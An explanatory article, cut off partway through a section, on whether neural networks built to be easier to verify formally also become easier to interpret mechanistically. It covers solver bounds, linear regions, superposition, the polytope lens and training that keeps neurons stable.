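# Do Neural Networks Built for Easier Verification Also Become Easier to Interpret?

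## What a solver needs and what an interpreter needs

A neural network is a function that computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and the training procedure, and training sets the weights. Nobody writes down the rule the finished network follows, and nobody can find it by inspecting millions of weights.

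Verification uses a program called a solver to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, though the proof may not show why the property holds. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations that its internal parts carry out. Such an explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong about an input that nobody tried.

Ordinary neural networks are hard to verify and hard to interpret, and researchers in both fields have proposed changing the networks as well as the tools. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) suggests smaller networks, simpler activation functions, low-precision arithmetic and pruning (removing weights that contribute little). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several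 ways to build networks that are easier to interpret, including training with sparse weights, where most connections are zero. Pruning and sparse training are closely related, so the two lists overlap. It is hard to tell whether the overlap goes further, because few studies measure both ease of verification and ease of interpretation on the same network.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a condition that defines a set of inputs, and a condition that describes forbidden outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines the task as a yes-or-no question. The answer is "no" if some input in the set produces a forbidden output, and "yes" otherwise. A "no" comes with such an input, called a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "yes" covers every input in the set, usually infinitely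 many, so testing inputs one by one cannot establish it.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. A property might require that the network never give a particular advisory when each input is within a specified range.

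For image classifiers, the property to be verified is usually robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the requirement that a network give the same label to an original input and any altered version within a distance Δ of it. The most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With a limit of 2/255, each colour value in a photograph can move by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof with a tiny limit guarantees almost nothing, but a large limit may allow changes that make the picture really show something else.

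Meng and colleagues also distinguish soundness from completeness. A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Users can easily check a counterexample, but they mostly take a proof on trust, and the organisers of the field's annual competition describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Many solvers also model the network with exact real numbers, but the network itself computes with rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

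### Bounds and case-splitting

A solver cannot try every input, so it computes limits on the values each neuron can take. The simplest method, interval bounds, starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and passes these limits forward layer by layer. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits, then adds the results. The method is fast and sound, but its limits are often loose because it does not track how neurons depend on one another.

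Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give a small example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, a second computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds keep only the range of each neuron, −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, so they give the sum a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width. Such errors multiply over many layers. Better methods keep each neuron's limits as linear formulas in the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels.

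The remaining difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the solver can prove that the sum entering a ReLU is never negative, it can treat the output as equal to that sum. If it can prove that the sum is never positive, it can treat the output as zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the solver handles it exactly. An unstable neuron is on for some inputs in the set and off for others, so its graph has a bend that no single linear formula can match. The solver therefore encloses the graph between straight lines. If the sum ranges from −1 to 3, for example, the upper line rises from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right. At a sum of zero, that line allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is zero, and this slack carries into every later layer.

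Sometimes the final limits rule out every forbidden output despite the slack, which completes the proof. Otherwise the solver uses branch-and-bound. It picks an unstable neuron and computes new limits twice, first assuming the neuron is on and then assuming it is off. Within each case the neuron is exactly linear, and the assumption often tightens the limits on other neurons. The solver discards a case if its limits exclude every forbidden output, and otherwise splits it again. Thirty unstable neurons allow more than a billion combinations of on and off, but a good solver discards most branches long before it reaches individual combinations. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) on that part of the input set, which is called a linear region.

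### How hard the problem is, and how far solvers have got

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the proof to the 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues that introduced the solver Reluplex. The proof turns 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables with "or".

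*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition test set that uses the same idea. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half flags any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A set of inputs satisfies the formula if it makes the first half's output reach 1 and none of the inputs are flagged. A solver that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such formula.

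The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. In the competition, four of the thirteen solvers settled all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding a proof for 1,982 and a counterexample for 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. The table gives the winner's results on some of the test sets.

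| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

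These rates are not directly comparable, because the people who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer problems removed the easy ones first, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. Still, the number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the VGG-16 network has well over a thousand times as many as the transformers, but its problems were far easier to solve. One other solver, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result deserves some caution, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

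Computing limits without case-splitting scales to larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports such limits for a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, but they settle a property only when they are tight enough.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify single layers of large language models and state that solvers do not yet scale to a full model. The input set is also a problem, because text is discrete and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces that these models read) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a solver cannot enumerate the inputs, so verification needs input sets with a structure that the solver can exploit.

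### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a network into parts that a person can name and show how those parts produce a behaviour. The parts are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. A feature might be a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or the fact that a text is in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations. If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its feature's strength.

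Interpreting a network would be easy if each direction coincided with one neuron, because a person could then label the neurons one at a time. Some neurons do work this way, such as several in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves and little else. Elhage and colleagues report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

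Superposition is the leading explanation. A network can often use more features than it has dimensions to store them in. A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store extra features in overlapping directions, but this causes interference, where one active feature makes others appear slightly active too.

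Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers as about 0.31 on its neighbours and −0.81 on the two directions further away. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and adding a small negative constant first can remove the positive ones. This works as long as two features are seldom active together.

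Superposition depends partly on the ReLU. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when two features share a single dimension and are rarely active, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every purely linear readout loses at least half of the variation in each. They also warn that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a network's features are at right angles to each other but aren't aligned with individual neurons, every neuron responds to several features without any superposition.

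Features explain what a network represents. A circuit is the part of the network responsible for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the name of the person who is to receive something. Hadad and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some of its neurons, attention heads or connections. To test a proposed circuit, researchers fix everything outside it at constant values, a step known as patching, and check whether the circuit still behaves like the whole network. Superposition makes circuits harder to interpret too, because a connection between two polysemantic neurons carries several unrelated signals at once. Many researchers therefore read features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few nameable features. The resulting explanation describes this substitute, and holds for the original network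 only as far as the two agree.

### How each field measures success

Verification researchers commonly report solve time, the number of unstable neurons and certified accuracy. Solve time depends on the solver, the hardware and the time limit, so solve times are comparable only within one experiment. The number of unstable neurons is closer to a property of the network, though it changes with the input set. In practice it also changes with the method, because a solver that computes loose bounds will count some stable neurons as unstable.

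Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. It depends on both the network and the solver. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers, both trained against computed worst-case bounds, with changes of up to 2/255. The narrower one classified 83.54% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. For 6.58% of the images, the solver ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The wider one was more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved. If every unresolved image were safe, the wider network would be more robust, by 74.61% to 72.62%, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

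Researchers usually measure interpretability by the size of a circuit, the share of neurons whose meaning can be put into words, and faithfulness. They conventionally treat a smaller circuit as easier to interpret. That seems reasonable but incomplete, since a circuit of ten polysemantic neurons may be harder to follow than one of thirty neurons with a single meaning each. The share of meaningful neurons depends on how a human or machine judge describes what activates each neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the features found are the network's own.

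Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or extracted circuit matches what the network computes. It is the closest thing interpretability has to a correctness condition, and researchers usually measure it as an average over examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A solver's result covers every input in the set it checks, including strange ones that would hardly affect an average. The two kinds of result can therefore differ for the same network and both be correct.

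### Three senses of "interpretable"

In research on networks built for verification, "interpretable" has at least three meanings, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

In one sense, a network is interpretable if an exact formula describes its behaviour near a particular input. Every ReLU network meets this standard, because it is a single affine function within each linear region. For ACAS Xu, the formula has five coefficients and a constant for each advisory, which an engineer can read, but for VGG-16 it has 150,528 coefficients for each class, which are almost useless to a reader. The formula also stops applying at the edge of the region, which may be very close to the input.

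Another sense of interpretability concerns saliency maps, pictures of which input pixels matter most to the answer. The simplest kind plots how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For a ReLU network, these values are the coefficients of the local formula. People tend to call a network interpretable in this sense when the map traces the outline of an object rather than looking like static. A clean map suggests that the network relies on sensible parts of the image, but it does not show how the network uses them.

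Mechanistic interpretability requires that a person can name the network's internal features and follow the steps connecting them, and that interventions on the parts confirm this account. This is by far the most demanding sense of interpretability. Evidence for the other two senses does not establish it, since a network could have short local formulas and tidy saliency maps while its neurons remain thoroughly polysemantic.

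### How the two aims could be related

Two incomplete arguments suggest that whatever makes a network hard to verify may also make it hard to interpret. In the small example, if x₁ and x₂ are features, then y₁ and y₂ are polysemantic neurons, since each responds to both. The same mixing makes the interval bounds twice as wide as necessary, but linear bounds remove this looseness while leaving the neurons just as mixed. Superposition suggests a second link, because the network relies on ReLUs to filter out interference, and a ReLU that switches between on and off forces a solver to split cases. However, a ReLU that switches often across a dataset may stay in one state throughout the small neighbourhood that a solver examines.

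There is firmer evidence that how hard a network is to verify or interpret depends on how it implements its function, not only on which function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool that Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed to the competition, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which makes the proof harder. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar change that affects interpretation. In a layer without an activation function, one can multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next set of weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now stands for a different mixture of features. In principle, a designer could therefore make a network easier to verify or to interpret without reducing its capability, though neither example shows that a single rewrite would do both.

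Perhaps the aims are distinct but work on one helps the other. Hadad and colleagues use a solver to check an explanation by computing the largest gap between a circuit and the full network over a whole set of inputs. Knowing a network's structure in advance can also make it easier to verify. The competition includes two-level lattice networks, which combine a fixed number of linear functions in a known pattern, and specialised algorithms can exploit that pattern to verify them quickly.

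Finally, the two aims may conflict over how wide a network's layers should be. Kuper and colleagues found in early experiments that solvers generally coped better with many narrow layers than with a few wide ones. In the competition's results, widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the share of unresolved images at the 2/255 limit but made no real difference at 8/255. Superposition is a reason to prefer wider layers, since a narrow layer has fewer dimensions to share among its features. Elhage and colleagues hope that a large enough model would avoid polysemantic neurons by giving each feature its own neuron. Neither group of verification researchers examined the features inside their networks, so the conflict is for now an inference from two separate lines of work.

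## Linear regions as a common description of a network

Verification and interpretability researchers have both used linear regions to describe ReLU networks. These regions are a natural unit for solvers, which work by case-splitting, and some interpretability researchers hoped they would also be natural units of meaning, so that both fields could study the same object. The mathematics of linear regions is short and exact, but the evidence that they are units of meaning is much more mixed.

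### From on/off states to a formula

A network with one hidden layer has a single layer between its input and output. This layer receives a list of numbers **x** and computes **z** = W**x** + **b**, where the matrix W holds the weights and **b** holds a constant for each neuron. It then applies a ReLU to each entry of **z**. The output layer computes **o** = V·ReLU(**z**) + **d**, with its own weights V and constants **d**.

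For any particular input, write 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each one that is off, and collect the digits in a list *c*. This list is the activation pattern, which some papers call a spline code. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the next step as masking. Wherever *c* has a 0, they replace that neuron's row of W and its entry of **b** with zeros. Call the results W_c and **b**_c. The output is then

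**o** = (V W_c) **x** + (V **b**_c + **d**)

Both bracketed terms stay constant as long as the pattern does, so the output is an affine function of the input.

The pattern also determines where this formula holds. A neuron with weights **w** and constant *b* is on when **w**·**x** + *b* ≥ 0 and off otherwise. Each neuron therefore contributes one linear inequality, which cuts the input space along a flat boundary and keeps one side. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities are those with pattern *c*, and they form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. In a 20-neuron example from Xu and colleagues, one region has only four sides.

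The same argument applies to deeper networks. Inside one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are affine in **x**, so each second-layer neuron also contributes a linear inequality in **x**. Its coefficients depend on the first layer's activation pattern, so the boundaries of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. The formulas for neighbouring regions agree on their shared boundary because a ReLU network is continuous.

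### A network with two neurons

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the plane into four wedges, each with its own formula.

| Neuron x₁ + x₂ | Neuron x₁ − x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₂ |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| off | on | x₂ − x₁ |
| off | off | 0 |

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that f is never negative when each input lies within 0.1 of the point (1, 0.2). On this set x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Both neurons are therefore stable, and f = 2x₂ throughout. Since x₂ is at least 0.1, f is at least 0.2, which completes the proof without any splitting.

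If the centre moves to (0.15, 0.1) and the radius stays the same, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.05 and 0.45, so its neuron is still on. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.15 and 0.25, so its neuron is unstable. Interval bounds subtract the largest possible second term, 0.25, from the smallest possible first term, 0.05, so they prove only that f is at least −0.20. No input produces both extremes, because the smallest first term requires x₁ = 0.05 and the largest second term requires x₁ = 0.25. Enclosing the unstable ReLU between straight lines raises the lower bound to −0.075, which is still not enough.

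We can find the exact minimum of f by splitting the unstable neuron into two cases. If the neuron is on, f = 2x₂, which is at least 0 because x₂ is. If it is off, f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.05. The minimum over the whole set is therefore 0, which f reaches at (0.15, 0).

Someone trying to interpret the network learns less from the same formulas. Near (1, 0.2), f = 2x₂ is exactly right, but it doesn't show what x₂ means. The formula is a reasonable start on an explanation if x₂ is the speed of an aircraft, but it explains very little if x₂ is the brightness of one pixel or the output of a polysemantic neuron in an earlier layer.

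The formula also doesn't show how the network computes its output. Both neurons respond to x₁, but the subtraction cancels its effect. A different network, 2·ReLU(x₂), has the same local formula near (1, 0.2) without using x₁. Yet at (−1, 0.2), the first network gives 0 and the second gives 0.4.

### Why regions multiply

Each new neuron can split every region that its boundary crosses, so a network with *N* neurons has at most 2^*N* activation patterns. The actual number is often far smaller when there are few inputs. For 20 neurons, 2^*N* is more than a million, but 20 straight lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. Xu and colleagues trained a 20-neuron network on a problem with two inputs and found 91 regions in the square they examined. In a second network, ten neurons in the first layer made 20 regions, and five more in the next layer raised the total to 41.

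Networks with many inputs lose this protection. Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *On Polytopes* gives the simplest case, a single layer that applies a ReLU separately to each of *d* inputs. This layer has one region for every combination of signs, or 2^*d* in all. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, that is about 10²³⁶ regions.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that just counting the regions is NP-hard and #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. They also find that papers use non-equivalent definitions of "linear region". For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two activation patterns but only one affine function, because it equals x everywhere. Counting patterns can therefore make a function look more complicated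 than it is.

A solver only has to deal with the regions that meet the set under test. Xu and colleagues' method starts from one input and computes its region. It then flips the state of one neuron at a time and solves a linear program to check whether any input has the new pattern. By moving from neighbour to neighbour, it eventually visits every region in the set. The property is easy to check in each region because the network is affine there. Xu and colleagues recommend the method for interpretability as well as verification, since the user gets a full list of regions and formulas. But the running time depends on how many neuron boundaries pass through the set, so a complete list is realistic only for small networks or small sets.

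Even for a small language model, such a list would be of little use to a reader. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that, across 220,738 samples, the first ReLU layer of a two-layer transformer had 67,313 distinct activation patterns and the second had 145,834. A table of the second layer's affine formulas would therefore have about two-thirds as many entries as there were samples.

A full transformer isn't piecewise linear, because its attention layers multiply activations together. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of regions, but for an idealised version made of affine pieces.

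### Exact explanations of small image classifiers

For very small networks, the affine formulas can serve as explanations. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that computes the formula for each region containing a training example. The coefficients show how much each pixel counts towards each class, and the inequalities define the region where those coefficients apply.

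On 600 test images from each of two tasks, OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME is a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Its models did not match the predictions exactly, and some of their predicted probabilities fell outside 0 to 1. OpenBox also explained similar images more consistently than LIME, because all images in a region share one formula. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation as it gave for the most similar image in the sample.

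Chu and colleagues trained each network twice, once normally and once with constraints that made the weights non-negative and sparse. The table gives the number of activation patterns they found.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Found, ordinary training | Found, constrained training | Test accuracy, ordinary / constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 | no test set |
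| Ankle boot or bag | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Coat or pullover | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 | 86.8% / 86.7% |

Chu and colleagues plotted the networks' coefficients for coats and pullovers as images. The ordinary network's coefficients looked cluttered, while the constrained network's clearly highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover. The constraints made the explanations easier to read and reduced the number of patterns, with almost no loss of accuracy.

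The results of Chu and colleagues are still weak evidence that making a network easier to verify also makes it easier to interpret. They judged readability by eye and did not measure how long a solver would take. They counted patterns over training examples scattered across the input space, but a solver deals with the neighbourhood of one input, where the number of patterns could be quite different. Their pictures are also saliency maps rather than mechanistic explanations.

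The same experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy a model can lose by having very few regions. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, has a single region. It scored 99.7% on boots and bags, nearly matching the network, but 83.9% on coats and pullovers, about three percentage points below the network. The loss seems to depend on how far the task is from being linear.

### The polytope lens

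In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed that regions could replace neurons and directions as the basic units of mechanistic interpretability. They were responding to a problem with treating features as directions. If a direction stands for a feature, lengthening the activation vector should strengthen the feature without changing what it is, but in a ReLU network a longer vector can switch later neurons on or off. When they scaled up the hidden activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in InceptionV1, its classification changed to cheetah.

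Within one region, no neuron switches on or off, so each direction keeps the same meaning. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so their formulas should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby regions that transform their inputs in similar ways. They tested three predictions of this idea on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, so its patterns record only whether each neuron is above zero, and its regions have no exact affine formula.

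#### Do regions have single meanings?

Their first prediction was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning. To test this, they grouped similar activations with a clustering algorithm and read the examples in each group. In both networks, most groups had a single meaning, such as one type of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA sequences or a particular emotion in GPT-2.

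They then clustered GPT-2's activation patterns, which record whether each neuron is on or off but not its value, and again found groups with a common meaning. One early group contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Although a pattern contains only on/off states, it stands for a list of inequalities that confine the activation to a small part of the space.

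This result is less impressive when regions are compared with directions. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as sums of a few recurring directions, to one layer of GPT-2. The directions it found were also largely monosemantic, as they were in InceptionV1, and they kept their meaning across the regions of a whole layer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small regions have coherent meanings, but it does not show that an interpreter needs regions to find those meanings.

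#### Do boundaries separate meanings?

The second prediction was that training places more region boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. To test this, Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose state differed between the two images in a pair. They divided this count by the distance between the two activation vectors, because images of different classes also tend to lie further apart.

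In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not have it, so the effect depends on training. Because it is an average over many pairs of images, it does not show that any particular boundary separates two concepts.

#### Do boundaries limit where a direction keeps its meaning?

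Third, Black and colleagues expected that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the network's answer where the vector crossed many boundaries. When they shrank the vector, they found a dense shell of boundaries roughly halfway to zero. The shell also appeared for random directions, though not in untrained networks.

When they lengthened the vector instead, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer changed repeatedly. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. The answer may change further out because a very long vector can move a long way in later layers even when its formula barely changes.

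#### What the regions leave unexplained

Black and colleagues concede that regions do not yet yield features that can be understood separately, which is a serious gap. If an image contains fur, grass and a collar, an interpreter wants to study each feature once and then recognise it in other combinations. Clustering instead assigns the whole activation to one group, as if only one feature could be present. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, later explained in an online discussion that the "one thing" a region means could itself be a combination of features. Black and colleagues say they are not sure whether the polytope lens is worth its extra complexity.

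Vaintrob makes the more basic objection that the exact shapes of individual regions are mostly "a geometric form of noise". If you draw a sine curve with many short straight lines, starting each new line at a random point, you can learn almost nothing about the curve from the lines' lengths. On average, though, a good approximation needs more lines where a curve bends sharply, so the density of regions carries some information about curvature.

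The results of the polytope lens fit this objection quite well. The successful tests used clusters of many regions or average densities, and none depended on the shape of a single region. A solver, by contrast, must account for every boundary, even an accidental one, because a counterexample might lie just beyond it.

### Larger regions in language models

More recently, researchers studying language models have looked for regions defined by the model's behavior rather than by the states of its neurons. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that small random changes to a real residual-stream vector hardly affect GPT-2's output. This flat response is an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector instead of a real one, the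 output began to change immediately.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran a model on two prompts and recorded each prompt's residual stream vector after the first layer at the last token. They then moved from one vector to the other in small steps, passing each intermediate vector through the rest of the model. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed almost constant, jumped near the middle and then stayed almost constant again. They call the flat parts stable regions. In OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger models and after longer training. Models with random weights showed no jump.

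Stable regions appear to be far larger than linear regions. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone changed sign between two prompts, but the output usually jumped only once. This count underestimates the number of boundaries crossed because it ignores the other layers and any neuron that switched and then switched back. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about size indirect because they did not measure the regions' volume or number.

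They also suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but the regions may reflect words more than concepts. The pairs of prompts with the smoothest transitions always shared their last token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps did not. Many of the smooth pairs had little else in common, such as two unrelated fragments that both ended in "the". After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends heavily on the token itself.

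Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, connect the larger regions with the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Large, they froze parts of the model while moving from one prompt to another. Freezing the output of the attention layers made little difference, but freezing the output of the MLPs, which contain the ordinary neurons, removed the plateaus completely. They then counted how many neurons switched at each step. The density of switches rose moderately where the output jumped, fairly consistently across layers. It showed no such rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus. Neuron boundaries thus seem to cluster at the edges of stable regions, though many also lie inside them.

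The edges of a plateau may also depend on the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, start from the theory that a network computing in superposition must suppress interference while still responding to real features. Such a network should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change that mixes two. They estimated directions for concepts such as gender from pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned a residual-stream vector towards a single direction or a mixture of two, and measured how far it could turn before leaving the plateau.

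They summarise the results with an exponent *p*. After adjusting for how sensitive each direction is, a value of 2 means mixtures break the plateau as easily as single directions. A higher value means mixtures have to go further. In Gemma-2-9B, the median was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones, and five other models also gave values above 2 for concept directions. The effect is small, since an exponent of 2.30 means an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go about 5% further than either direction alone.

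The exponent could be larger for the model's true features, which the estimated directions only approximate. In a toy network with known features, it was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as the researchers turned the directions away from those features. The plateaus might still have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

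Another way to find regions is to look at where activations gather. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. Some cover a single word, such as "National", and others a broad theme, such as films or emotions. In most settings, moving an activation towards a cloud's centre steered the model's output better than using a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

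Describing an activation by its cloud and its position within that cloud restores some of the detail that plain clustering loses. But these clouds are statistical summaries of data. The network's weights do not determine their edges, and the network does not follow a single formula inside each one, so a solver cannot reason exactly with them as it can with linear regions.

### What each field gains from regions

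Linear regions split a hard verification problem into easy ones. Each region's activation pattern determines a formula for the network's output and the exact boundaries within which that formula holds. A solver can use both without any interpretation of the neurons.

The number of regions in the whole input space is nevertheless a poor target for a designer who wants easy proofs. The two-neuron network has four regions in total, but the set around (1, 0.2) touches only one of them. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many boundaries pass through the set being verified, and some training methods try to keep boundaries out of such sets. Boundaries also tend to gather between classes, which may help a little, but in InceptionV1 this tendency was too weak to suggest much benefit.

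For interpretability, the main benefit of a linear region is that its inequalities give the exact limits of a local explanation, which an interpreter working only from examples would have to guess. Unfortunately, the region is usually much too small to be useful. Stable regions are closer to a useful size, but their limits are estimated by sampling. Janiak and colleagues tested 50 points on each line between two prompts, so they could have missed a narrow exception between two tested points or anywhere off the line.

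A solver could in principle close that gap by proving that the output changes by less than a stated amount throughout a proposed stable region. This proof would be very hard for present solvers because thousands of neurons switch inside the region. It would also show only that those activations produce similar outputs, and a person would still have to work out what the activations have in common.

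## Training neurons not to switch

Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of how close each neuron is to switching, so it can leave a solver with many unstable neurons to split. Several groups have changed the training objective so that fewer neurons switch near the training examples, which makes proofs much faster. Accuracy drops very slightly on easy tasks but severely on harder ones, and there is little evidence that the change makes networks easier to interpret.

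### A penalty on unstable neurons

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training objective. If *u* and *l* are the upper and lower limits of the sum entering a neuron's ReLU, across all the allowed changes to one training image, then the product *u*·*l* is positive when the neuron is stable and negative when it is unstable.

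The obvious penalty would depend only on the sign of the product. But a sign jumps from one value to the other and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, no slope to follow. Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute:

−tanh(1 + *u*·*l*)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A neuron with limits of 1 and 3 gets a penalty of about −1, and a neuron with limits of −1 and 3 gets 0.96. Training minimizes the usual loss plus the sum of these penalties multiplied by a small weight.

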